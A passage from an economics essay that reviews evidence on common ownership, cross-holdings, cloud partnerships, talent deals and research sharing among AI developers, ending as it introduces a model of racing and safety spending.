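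### Airline fares

Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) started the modern debate with *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*. They combined a 10% sample of American airline tickets from 2001 to 2014 with data on who owned the airlines, and calculated the modified concentration index for each route in each quarter. Shared ownership raised the index by roughly ten times the amount that regulators, under the merger guidelines of the time, presumed likely to increase market power. Fares on a route tended to rise when shared ownership added more to its index. The economists estimated that fares were about 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership.

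Ownership and fares can move together for many reasons, so the study also used a merger between two shareholders. BlackRock bought Barclays Global Investors, another large asset manager, in 2009, and airline fares are very unlikely to have influenced the decision. Fares rose more on routes where combining the two portfolios raised the index more. This is the more persuasive part of the study. But the increase in the index on each route still depended on how the airlines had divided the passengers before the merger, and routes with several strong airlines may have recovered differently from the 2008–2009 recession.

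Two later papers reached the opposite conclusion. *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership: Economic Foundations and Empirical Evidence* (Kennedy, O'Brien, Song and Waehrer, 2017) replaced the index with measures of each airline's incentives, and also estimated a full model of demand and pricing. Neither method produced evidence that common ownership had raised fares. *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone, 2022) reproduced the original correlation but traced it to the airlines' market shares in the index, and found that the data on ownership and control contributed nothing. The result was also sensitive to assumptions about shareholders' control of airlines in bankruptcy, which was common in the industry at the time. Azar and co-authors have published a reply defending their finding.

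### Why concentration regressions mislead

The index is a problem because it mixes ownership with market shares. Suppose two airlines fly a route and each gives the other's profit a weight of 0.5. If each carries half of the passengers, shared ownership adds 2 × 0.5 × 50 × 50 = 2,500 points to the index. One of them then finds a cheaper way to run the route, cuts its fares and wins 80% of the passengers. The addition falls to 2 × 0.5 × 80 × 20 = 1,600 points, even though ownership has not changed.

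Measured common ownership has fallen by 900 points and fares have dropped, even though no shares have changed hands. Lower costs caused both changes, but in a regression the drop in fares would appear to result from weaker common ownership. Researchers can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by controlling for ordinary concentration and for fixed differences between routes.

Better studies use changes in ownership unrelated to market conditions, or test directly which theory of pricing fits the data. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson took the second approach in *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry* (2021). Researchers can see cereal prices in supermarket scanner data, but not production costs. Each theory of pricing implies a markup, which they can subtract from the price to get an implied cost. If the theory is right, the implied cost should not vary with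 factors that affect only the markup, such as changes in the products that rivals sell.

This test compared the costs implied by common-ownership pricing with those implied by ordinary profit-seeking, and common-ownership pricing failed. The cereal makers appeared to ignore their shareholders' stakes in rivals when setting prices. Cereal seems a fair place to look for the effect, since a few companies dominate the business and large investors hold shares in several of them, but it is only one industry.

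In *Common Ownership and Market Entry*, Newham, Seldeslachts and Banal-Estañol (2018) studied which generic drug makers entered US markets as brand-name drugs lost their legal protection. A one-standard-deviation increase in common ownership between the brand's maker and a potential entrant was associated with a 9% to 13% lower probability of entry.

An effect on entry is easier to believe than an effect on everyday prices, because entry is a single large decision made by senior managers, and it can cost the incumbent far more than the entrant gains. If a generic maker expects to earn $10 million (an invented figure) and the brand would lose $50 million, giving the brand's profit a weight of just 0.2 is enough to cancel the gain from entering. The finding is still a correlation, though, and generic makers that share investors with the big brands are often large listed companies, which may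 choose their markets differently for other reasons.

Cross-holdings have received less attention. In *The Product Market Impact of Minority Stake Acquisitions*, Nain and Wang (2018) found that prices and margins in an industry tended to rise after firms bought minority stakes in rivals. Such purchases are closer to what Alphabet and Amazon have done. However, they may not have caused the increases, because firms may also buy into rivals when they expect an industry to become more profitable.

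Overall, these studies give little reason to think that diversified funds raise prices much. They are more consistent with an effect when a competitor owns the stake, or when a firm is deciding whether to enter a market.

### Falling model prices

AI models have become much cheaper while their developers' ownership has become more entangled. Morningstar, an investment research company, estimates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, according to an AFP report on TechCentral.ie. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

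These two trends do not show that common ownership makes AI cheaper, and concluding that it does would be the airline mistake in reverse. Better chips and more efficient models reduce the cost of a given level of performance, so prices would have fallen whoever owned the developers.

The fall in prices shows that developers have not held prices steady while costs dropped, as a tight cartel might. But it provides almost no evidence about effects of the size that theory predicts for a silent stake. In the simple two-firm market of the previous section, a stake like Alphabet's in Anthropic raised the price by nearly 5%. If shared stakes had raised Morningstar's figure by the same proportion, the price without them would have been about 48 cents. The fall would then have been 97.2% instead of 97.1%, a difference too small to see in the data.

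A better measure would be developers' margins on each model, which they do not publish. Researchers could also study changes in ownership that came about by accident. For example, Alphabet gained a stake in the company behind Grok when SpaceX and xAI merged in February 2026. Researchers could test whether Gemini's prices then changed more in the uses where customers switch between Gemini and Grok. But with a profit weight of only about 0.04, the effect would probably be too small to detect.

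Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how far any shared owner could raise prices. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that they trail closed models by about four months on average, according to TechCentral.ie. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, open models handled more than half of all text in August 2026, up from 13% in April.

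Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending on Vercel, though it must have handled less than half of the text. Its customers therefore paid, on average, roughly twice as much per unit of text as everyone else on the platform, and probably more. Cheap open models limit what developers can charge for routine work, but buyers of the most capable models will pay much more. If competition between Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT weakened, prices would be most likely to rise for those buyers.

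### When the owner also supplies the computing power

A stake in a rival also affects competition when the owner sells the rival something essential. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to developers whose models compete with their own, and run marketplaces where businesses buy access to those models. Each could give a rival less computing power, charge it more or display its models less prominently. Lawyers call this foreclosure. A supplier can do it without owning a stake in any developer, but a stake changes which developers it would want to favour.

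Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud providers might favour their own models in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which drew on an earlier confidential draft, reports that Amazon and Google brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. They also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and Anthropic acknowledged in the draft that this could affect how much computing power they allocate to it and how hard they sell its models.

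Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus because they may be sued over any they omit, so the warning is not evidence that any provider has favoured its own models. But the dependence is real, and the figures allow an estimate of how much Amazon's stake reduces its temptation to do so.

By Reuters' calculation, the cloud providers kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude they sold in 2025. Suppose that a business is about to spend $100 through Amazon on either Claude or Amazon's own model, and that Amazon would make $60 on its own model, which is an invented figure. If the customer chooses Claude:

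- Amazon keeps a fee of about $16.
- The other $84 goes to Anthropic. It is nearly all profit if Anthropic is using computing power that it has to pay for anyway.
- Amazon's shares and convertible notes give it an interest in about 24% of that profit, or $20.

Amazon makes $36 in all, so it would still earn $24 more by selling its own model, compared with $44 more if it had no stake. The stake removes almost half of Amazon's reason to steer customers away from Claude, but gives it a new reason to steer them away from developers in which it owns nothing. Anthropic is therefore probably safer than it would be if Amazon were only its supplier, while an unaffiliated start-up is probably less safe.

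The same reasoning applies to Nvidia's chips. Shishene Jing, who worked on the US Federal Trade Commission's study of AI partnerships, argues in ProMarket that Nvidia could favour the developers it has invested in when it allocates scarce chips, but adds that no public evidence suggests it has done so. Nvidia owns about 4% of OpenAI, so giving up $1 of chip revenue to help OpenAI would pay only if OpenAI gained at least $25, which is a strong deterrent in normal times. But if chips are so scarce that several customers would pay the same price for the same batch, choosing OpenAI costs Nvidia nothing, and even a 4% stake could be enough to decide who gets it. Nvidia also has an interest in keeping many competing customers, which is a reason not to favour OpenAI.

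Foreclosure can also be a concern when the supplier holds no stake in the developer. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic, although its own Grok models compete with Claude. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites SpaceX's prospectus for a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a right to cancel. Over three years that comes to $45 billion, the total Jing gives. Jing warns that SpaceX could use the contract as leverage over Anthropic, or could earn so much from Anthropic that it no longer wants to compete hard. The right to cancel increases the risk of leverage. It also somewhat reduces the risk of weaker competition, because SpaceX can't count on the income.

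### What FTC staff found in the partnership contracts

Most of what outsiders know about the terms of these deals comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities. In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to hand over documents on three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. Its staff published the report a year later with confidential details removed, so readers often learn that "at least one" partnership had a certain term but not which one. The staff did not offer the report as a formal legal or economic analysis, and the documents run only to September 2024.

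All three partnerships required the developer to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon before the second half arrived. Google had invested $2.55 billion, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion with it. The staff called this circular spending. It reduces the investor's risk, since part of the money comes back as sales and the investor keeps the data centres. One provider noted internally that if the developer failed, it could rent the capacity to others or use it itself. A provider had said publicly that its investment and the cloud contract were separate, but internal documents suggested that several companies saw the two as linked.

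The spending commitments have since grown larger than the investments. NDTV Profit reports that by the time of the prospectus, Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud. If Anthropic uses less, it must pay the difference. Amazon's investment can cover only a small part of this spending, so the rest will have to come from customers and other investors.

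Such contracts make it expensive for Anthropic to move to a cheaper supplier, which protects Amazon's cloud business. They also make it cheap for Anthropic to serve one more customer, because it has already promised to pay for the servers. A developer with idle capacity under such a contract has good reason to cut its prices to use that capacity, which benefits customers for as long as there is capacity to spare.

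Several partnerships restricted how the developer could deal with other companies. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as the ones it sold directly, so it could not release a new model first or attract customers with a much better version. One provider's internal list of aims also included price parity. Discounts would be more expensive for a developer that agreed to this, because it would have to extend any price cut for its direct customers to its partner's customers too. It is unclear from the published text whether any developer agreed.

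Technical barriers add to the contractual ones. Software written for Amazon's or Google's chips must be rewritten to run on other chips, and each company offers its chips only in its own cloud. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and its public code suggests the move was still under way 17 months later.

The providers also learned a lot about their partners' businesses. At least one saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. Another described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for forecasting what infrastructure AI would need. Through their marketplaces, the providers can see which models businesses use most, including those from developers they have not partnered with. A provider could use this information to decide which products to copy or where to cut prices. The staff raised this possibility but reported no case of it, and they called for further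 work on how large the advantage is.

Executives at one cloud provider agreed in a meeting that "double-spend[ing]" on generative AI made no sense, given what the company had already invested in its partner. Based on the generic-drug study, one would expect a part-owner to compete less in this way. But the executives may have wanted only to avoid paying twice for the same research, which would save money without necessarily harming customers. In another document, a provider described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive, which suggests that it still planned to compete. All three providers have since trained their own models.

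The staff also worried about developers outside the partnerships. One provider wrote internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips, and complained of hoarding. In a 2023 document, a provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing power. Developers reported waiting months for chips on the major clouds. The partnerships may have made the shortage worse for smaller companies, but demand for AI chips was growing so fast that queues would have formed anyway. The staff could not say whether access had improved by the time they published.

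Jing draws a stronger conclusion from the same study and argues that the deals in effect tied investment to cloud purchases, so smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave could not compete for the developers' business without similar amounts of capital. Later contracts weaken this argument, because smaller companies have won some of the business, though the big providers have taken most of it. OpenAI signed an $11.9 billion contract with CoreWeave in March 2025. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, in the newsletter thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda.

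### Does the investment pay for entry that would not otherwise happen?

The opposing argument is based on the cost of entering the market. Barnett (2026) argues in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that the partnerships divide labour efficiently, with large companies supplying money and data centres and independent developers supplying the research. OpenAI needed billions of dollars before it had a working business model. Venture capitalists might well have refused to take that risk, and a company with no revenue could hardly have sold shares to the public. Without Microsoft, Barnett suggests, OpenAI might still be a little-known start-up, and Google would face one fewer competitor in search.

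Critics of the partnerships therefore have to say what would have happened without them. Microsoft's stake reduced competition if OpenAI would otherwise have been independent with the same resources, but increased it if OpenAI would otherwise have arrived years later or not at all. Barnett thinks regulators have compared the deals with an ideal that was never available, and warns that blocking such investment would push AI development into the few companies that can pay for it themselves.

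Barnett also disputes how much the deals restricted developers. In January 2025, OpenAI's exclusive arrangement with Microsoft became a right of first refusal, which let Microsoft match other offers. That right ended in October. OpenAI bought computing power from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. By June 2025 it was reportedly selling business versions of ChatGPT at a discount that took customers from Microsoft, its largest investor. The profit-weight model predicts this behavior from a part-owned firm.

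The breadth of the investment is also part of the argument. Barnett lists 13 large technology firms and counts 648 AI companies in which they invested between July 2019 and December 2025, mostly makers of applications and tools. The total overstates the number of companies because it adds up each firm's holdings, so it counts a company more than once if several of the firms invested in it. AI21, a developer of language models, appears under five of the 13. The repeated entries also show how often these firms invest in the same company.

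Barnett's argument is strongest for the early years. Microsoft put its first $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, when few others would have risked anything like that amount. The argument is much weaker for the investments of 2026. By then hundreds of investors had backed OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to figures from its prospectus that thezvi quotes. With that much money, Anthropic does not need Amazon's or Google's investment to survive, although it may still need their data centres.

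The argument is also a better justification for the investment than for the terms attached to it. Microsoft kept a stake of about 27% in OpenAI when it gave up its right of first refusal, so exclusivity is evidently not essential to a large investor, at least once the developer is strong enough to bargain. A start-up looking for its first billion dollars has less choice, and may have to accept exclusivity or parity terms to get the money at all.

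Recent entrants offer some support to each side. Moonshot, whose models now undercut Claude on price, has Alibaba and Tencent among its investors. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and had no backing from a cloud provider. Barnett cites estimates that put its total development and infrastructure costs at about $500 million. That is far more than the few million dollars in early reports, but still within reach of a wealthy private backer.

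## Sharing of talent, research and chips under one owner

A shared owner can affect what developers discover as well as what they charge. When one AI company finds a better way to train a model, others may learn it from a published paper, from a researcher who changes jobs or from the model itself. Economists call the benefit to other firms a research spillover. For example, Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*. A company that maximises only its own profit ignores what its research is worth to rivals, so it does less research than would be best for the industry as a whole. An owner with shares in several companies has a reason to take that benefit to rivals into account.

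### When shared ownership increases research

López and Vives (2019), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, worked out when this reason is strong enough to matter. In their main model, n identical firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to produce and how much research to do to lower its costs. One unit of research by a firm lowers each rival's costs as much as σ units of the rival's own research would. The spillover rate, σ, lies between zero and one. Every firm gives each rival's profit the same weight, κ. (López and Vives write β for σ and λ for κ.)

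Raising κ has two opposite effects on research. Each firm sells less, because taking customers from a rival is now less attractive, and a cost saving is worth less to a firm that sells fewer units. But each firm also counts part of what its research saves the others. If demand is a straight line, the gain to a firm from one more unit of research, at a given level of costs, is proportional to

(1 + κσ(n − 1)) / (n + 1 + κ(n − 1))

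The savings to rivals are in the top line and the lost sales are in the bottom line. The whole fraction rises with κ only if

σ > 1 / (n + 1)

Shared ownership increases research only if the spillover rate, the fraction of the benefit from a firm's research that each rival gets, is above 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of firms. The threshold is a third with two firms and a fifth with four. If two firms with no stake in each other merge completely, the gain from research falls by 10% when the spillover rate is 0.2 and rises by about 9% when it is 0.45.

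For curved demand, the condition is σ(1 + n + δΛ) > 1, where Λ = 1 + κ(n − 1) and δ measures the curvature, which is zero for a straight line. If δ is negative enough, meaning the price falls steeply at first and then levels off as more is sold, shared ownership reduces research however large the spillovers are.

More research helps customers only if the firms also sell more, which requires σ(1 + σ(n − 1)) > H, where H is lower when research is more effective at cutting costs. López and Vives found a middle range of spillovers in which shared ownership increases research but also raises prices.

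The model also assumes that the firms give the same weight to each other's profits, which is not true of Alphabet and Anthropic. In the earlier two-firm market with a silent stake, the same reasoning implies that the part-owned firm does more research at any spillover rate σ, because it sells more. The firm holding the stake does more only if σ is above two thirds, because it has cut its own sales and its rival has not. Their combined research rises if σ is above one third. If Alphabet's stake has any such effect, it probably shifts some research from Google to Anthropic.

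Spillovers seem large enough in many industries for the effect to be positive. Vives (2019), in *Common ownership, market power, and innovation*, cites an estimate by Bloom and co-authors that puts the average spillover rate among American firms at 0.4 to 0.5, though it varies widely between industries. The rate for frontier AI could be higher, because researchers change employers often and good open models are available to everyone, or lower, because the leading developers now publish much less about their methods than they did in 2020. Evidence from listed companies is mixed. Vives cites one study in which companies with large shareholders in common got more patents from each research dollar, and another that found low investment in concentrated industries with a lot of common ownership.

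Ownership can also change the spillover rate, σ. Two companies with the same parent can share code, data and the results of failed experiments that neither would show to an outsider, which moves σ towards one within the group. For AI, this probably matters more than any change in how much a manager cares about a rival's profit.

### Start-ups that share investors

Venture-capital firms are a better place to look for these effects than large funds, because they often have board seats and can stop a project by refusing to fund it. *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Li, Liu and Taylor, 2023) covers 1,045 early-stage drug projects at 481 American start-ups with 764 venture investors, according to Knowledge at Wharton. An earlier draft reported that 39% of the start-ups shared an investor with a close competitor.

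The three economists looked at what a start-up did after a competitor made progress on a closely related drug. If the two shared an investor, the lagging start-up was less likely to advance its own project or get more venture funding. Some of these start-ups turned to projects that did not overlap. The effect was stronger where research was expensive, as one would expect if investors wanted to avoid paying for the same work twice. It was also stronger where the drugs were more alike and had few other competitors, which suggests that investors wanted market power for the surviving drug. Patients may benefit when investors avoid duplicate research, but they may be harmed when investors seek market power.

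Eldar and Grennan (2024) found more favourable effects in *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth*. At different times, states changed their laws to let companies waive certain claims against investors and directors with interests in competing businesses, and Eldar and Grennan compared start-ups before and after these changes. After the changes, venture firms invested more within single industries, and more directors sat on the boards of several start-ups. Start-ups that shared an investor with others in their industry raised more money, failed less often and were more likely to end in a successful sale or listing. Eldar and Grennan attribute most of this to the shared directors, who could carry information between companies.

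The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Li and his co-authors followed one project when a sibling company got ahead, while Eldar and Grennan followed whole companies over a longer period. A start-up that drops a losing drug and moves to another can count as a held-back project in the first study and a survivor in the second. The economist Mario Leccese found that start-ups raised more capital when their venture firm had already backed a competitor, but the competitors backed first often did worse. An average gain can therefore include losses for the companies backed first.

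These findings apply better to small AI companies than to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shared investors cannot cancel a training run. Khosla Ventures, for example, has invested in at least four companies that make AI coding tools, including Cognition, Replit, Lovable and Emergent. Vinod Khosla said in a statement to Bloomberg that they were going after very different markets. That may be true, but the drug study suggests that a shared investor would also have reason to keep them in separate markets.

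### Google Brain and DeepMind

Google owned two leading AI laboratories for nine years. It started Google Brain in 2011 and bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. Each laboratory had a profit weight of one on the other, so theory predicts that they would have pooled their work, but they mostly did not. DeepMind kept its own management and sought more independence from Google. By 2022 both teams were training large language models, including LaMDA and PaLM at Brain and Gopher and Chinchilla at DeepMind.

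The last of these shows the waste that duplication caused. In March 2022 DeepMind reported, from experiments that led to Chinchilla, that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. The best ratio was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter (a number adjusted during training). Less than a week later, Brain published PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per parameter. By DeepMind's rule, the same computing power would have been better used to train a model of roughly 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens, which would also have been much cheaper to run.

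Google merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind became head of Google DeepMind, and Jeff Dean of Brain became chief scientist. The company pooled researchers and computing power for one family of models, Gemini, which it released that December. Common ownership had made this pooling possible since 2014, but it also required a strong outside competitor and a change of management.

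The merger also ended useful duplication. If two independent teams each have a 30% chance of a breakthrough, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%. A merged team would need a 51% chance of its own to match that. López and Vives leave this out because research in their model lowers costs by a predictable amount.

Google also restricted publication more tightly around the same time. According to The Washington Post, Dean told staff in February 2023 that Google would hold back papers until it had turned the work into products. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. The first restriction came before the merger, so competition with OpenAI is a more likely cause than the merger. The merger helped ideas spread within Google, while the restrictions delayed their release to everyone else.

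### Staff and chips at Musk's companies

Elon Musk has moved people and equipment between companies that had different shareholders at the time. In June 2024 CNBC reported, citing internal Nvidia emails, that Musk had Nvidia send X 12,000 H100 chips that Tesla had ordered. The H100 was then among the best chips available for training AI. In return, Tesla was to get chips from X's later orders. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to switch the chips on, so they would have sat in a warehouse.

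Whether Tesla lost anything in the swap depends on whether its data centre was ready for the chips. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour for each chip, the use of 12,000 of them is worth about $22 million a month. Tesla's shareholders bore that loss, and X gained a head start, if Tesla could have used the chips at the time. If the data centre was not ready, the swap cost Tesla almost nothing and let X use chips that would otherwise have sat idle.

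Musk gave a similar defence of staff moves. When the engineer Ethan Knight left Tesla for xAI in 2024, Musk said that Knight would otherwise have joined OpenAI. That may well be true of Knight, but the argument is harder to apply to a steady flow of people. Tesla shareholders have sued over the founding of xAI and its hiring from Tesla.

Staff from SpaceX moved into xAI after the two companies merged in February 2026. *SpaceX and xAI* (Wayt, 2026) reports that by May every co-founder of xAI except Musk had left, and the SpaceX executive Michael Nicolls was running the company. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports that in June a Starlink engineer, Jack Garabedian, took over the team of several hundred experts who help to train Grok. The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* describes Musk moving staff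 from Starlink and Tesla to replace dozens of engineers and data trainers who had left. Common control let Musk fill those gaps quickly, but the replacements may not be as good at training a chatbot as the people who left.

The companies also trade with each other. Electrek (2026) found in SpaceX's prospectus that xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025, mainly large batteries for its data centres. SpaceX bought $144 million worth, up from $4 million the year before. Tesla and SpaceX are also planning two joint projects, Terafab for making chips and Macrohard for AI software. When SpaceX filed the prospectus in May, the two companies had not settled who would own the resulting technology. Who owns it matters a good deal while the companies have different shareholders, but would matter much less if they merged.

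### Joint training before the Cursor deal closed

SpaceX and Cursor pooled their research before either owned the other. In March 2026 two of Cursor's product leaders, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, joined SpaceX, according to iDNES.cz's *Musk rozšiřuje své portfolio*. In April the companies announced they would train models together, and SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor. Cursor described itself as "bottlenecked by compute", while xAI had a vast data centre but was behind in coding.

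By June, Cursor employees had been working in xAI's offices for weeks. The training data for the companies' joint model, Grok 4.5, included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how programmers and AI agents work on code, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* that the two companies meant the model to compete with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Grok 4.6 followed in August, two days before the purchase closed.

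A contract was enough for the companies to share data, methods and chips on a large scale, though the option to buy Cursor probably made this easier. Cursor would ordinarily have been reluctant to give its most valuable data to a competitor, but it had less to fear from one that was likely to buy it at an agreed price. Ownership may still improve the arrangement, since neither side now has to worry about what happens when the contract ends.

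Pooling can also transfer data by accident. An old copy of Cursor's code ended up in Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an unfair advantage on Cursor's coding test. The company said it did not know how large the advantage was and removed the data for future models.

SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to Business Standard's *Elon Musk's SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of AI startup Cursor*. When it lends chips to its own teams, such as Cursor, it gives up income that a competitor might have paid.

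### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology

A licence gives Microsoft much of what a parent company would get from OpenAI's research. Under the terms the companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end earlier, in 2030 or when a panel of experts confirms that OpenAI has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever comes first. Microsoft may also pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

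Under the licence, technology moves mainly from OpenAI to Microsoft. This saves Microsoft from repeating OpenAI's work, but OpenAI's discoveries can strengthen a company that competes with it for business customers. Microsoft's stake of about 23% in OpenAI doesn't compensate OpenAI for this, because OpenAI owns no part of Microsoft.

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's research seems to have helped prevent an acquisition by OpenAI. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding assistant, for about $3 billion. Press reports at the time named the licence as an obstacle because it might have given Windsurf's technology to Microsoft, which sells a competing assistant, GitHub Copilot. The deal lapsed in July, and Google hired Windsurf's leaders almost at once.

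### Hiring the team without buying the company

Google's arrangement with Windsurf was a reverse acquihire, in which a company hires a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the start-up. National Law Review's *How AI talent deals are testing Clayton Act Section 7* describes the usual structure, in which the large company pays a substantial fee and hires the founders and best researchers, and the start-up keeps its technology because the licence is not exclusive. The fee gives the start-up's investors a return, so they have less reason to object when the team leaves.

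Three deals show how the method has grown:

- Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of the roughly 70 staff of Inflection in March 2024, and paid about $650 million. Inflection had been training its own chatbot and afterwards turned to services for businesses.
- Google paid $2.4 billion for its licence from Windsurf in July 2025 and hired the chief executive, a co-founder and several researchers for Google DeepMind. Cognition, another maker of coding tools, bought what remained within days.
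- Nvidia licensed technology from the chip start-up Groq in December 2025 and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, along with other leaders. CNBC put the price at $20 billion. Groq continued to run its cloud service under a new chief executive, and the Justice Department has since looked into the deal.

A reverse acquihire affects the smaller company differently from a minority stake. Amazon profits if Anthropic does well, so it has some reason to want Anthropic to succeed. Google took no stake in Windsurf, so it gained nothing from the success of the business left behind. In a deal like Google's, the smaller company loses its best people, and the company that took them has no financial reason to compete with it less aggressively. Customers may still gain if the team achieves more with Google's computing power than it could have alone.

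Sometimes the hiring company already had ties to the start-up. Microsoft had invested in Inflection in 2023, and Reid Hoffman, an Inflection co-founder, sat on Microsoft's board. Such ties help the hiring company judge whom to hire and agree on terms that satisfy the other investors.

### Leaks through a shared investor

Shared directors helped start-ups in Eldar and Grennan's study, but they could also harm the company that is ahead. A director who tells one company that a certain method failed at another saves it months of work. The portfolio as a whole gains, but the company that paid for the experiment now has a stronger competitor. In AI, the most useful secrets may be short enough to pass on in conversation, such as which kind of training data worked or when a rival plans its next release.

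Leaks of this kind can reduce research. Vives shows that companies have a reason to invest less when they expect much of what they learn to reach rivals before prices are set. Shared ownership can offset this if managers take the rivals' gains into account. An investor with a small stake and access to confidential reports creates the leak without the offset, because nobody at the company gives weight to that investor's other holdings.

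Companies can respond by limiting what investors see. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in Musk's lawsuit against the company that investors with access to its confidential information would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in competitors. Some start-ups have discussed non-disclosure agreements with their investors, according to the Los Angeles Times. Such agreements are hard to enforce against an investor who uses confidential information to give advice but doesn't repeat it.

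By acquiring Cursor, SpaceX gained another possible source of such information. The Decoder reported that Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, owned a recruiting firm that helped OpenAI and other leading developers hire staff. A recruiter knows which skills its clients are looking for and what they will pay. There is no public evidence that SpaceX has used this knowledge against the firm's clients.

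### Weaker bidding for researchers

An owner of two developers may also prefer that they not compete for the same people. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic pays a researcher $4 million a year and would pay up to $10 million to keep them, and that the researcher's work would be worth $12 million to Google. If Alphabet had no stake in Anthropic, Google would offer just over $10 million, hire the researcher and gain nearly $2 million. If Google makes no offer, Anthropic keeps a profit of $6 million on the researcher, and Alphabet's 13.7% share of that is worth $0.82 million.

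Google still does better by bidding. It would pass up only hires it expected to bring in less than $0.82 million, so a silent stake of this size affects marginal cases. In this example, the profit weight would have to exceed one third to stop the offer. An owner with full control of both companies would have no reason to let them bid against each other. It could move the researcher to the job where they were worth more and pay only what an outside employer would offer.

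Technology companies have made agreements before that suppressed bidding for staff. In September 2010 the US Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over deals not to approach one another's employees with job offers, and settled with all six the same day. The deals covered all the companies' staff and were not tied to any joint project. The settlement barred similar agreements for five years. Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit on behalf of about 64,000 workers. The economist Matthew Gibson estimated in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (2021) that the agreements had lowered salaries at the companies by roughly 5%.

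Several of these companies had leaders in common. Eric Schmidt ran Google while sitting on Apple's board, Intel's chief executive was a Google director, and Steve Jobs had run both Apple and Pixar. In 2007 Jobs complained to Schmidt about a Google recruiter who had approached an Apple engineer, and Google dismissed the recruiter. These ties made the agreements easier to reach and enforce but did not replace them. This suggests that partial overlap in ownership or on boards would not by itself keep pay down.

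AI developers still compete fiercely for researchers despite their shared investors. In 2025 Altman said that Meta, which owned no part of OpenAI, had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. As long as one well-funded developer has not joined any understanding to limit competition for staff, the others have to match its offers or lose researchers.

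## Effects on racing and on spending for safety

AI developers compete to be first as well as to win customers and staff. A developer in a hurry may test a model less thoroughly, or release it before anyone understands its weaknesses. Researchers call this racing. An owner with shares in two developers has less reason to want either to race, because it gains if either finishes first and loses on both if a disaster ruins the industry.

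### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the best-known model of such a race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can get ahead by cutting safety. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity" towards its rivals.

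A company that cares only about profit and owns no part of its rival gets nothing when the rival wins, so its enmity, e, is 1. If it gives the rival's profit a weight of κ, as described earlier, the rival's safe win is worth κ to it, so κ corresponds to 1 − e. Enmity can also be below 1 for reasons unrelated to ownership, since most researchers would presumably prefer a competitor's success to a disaster.

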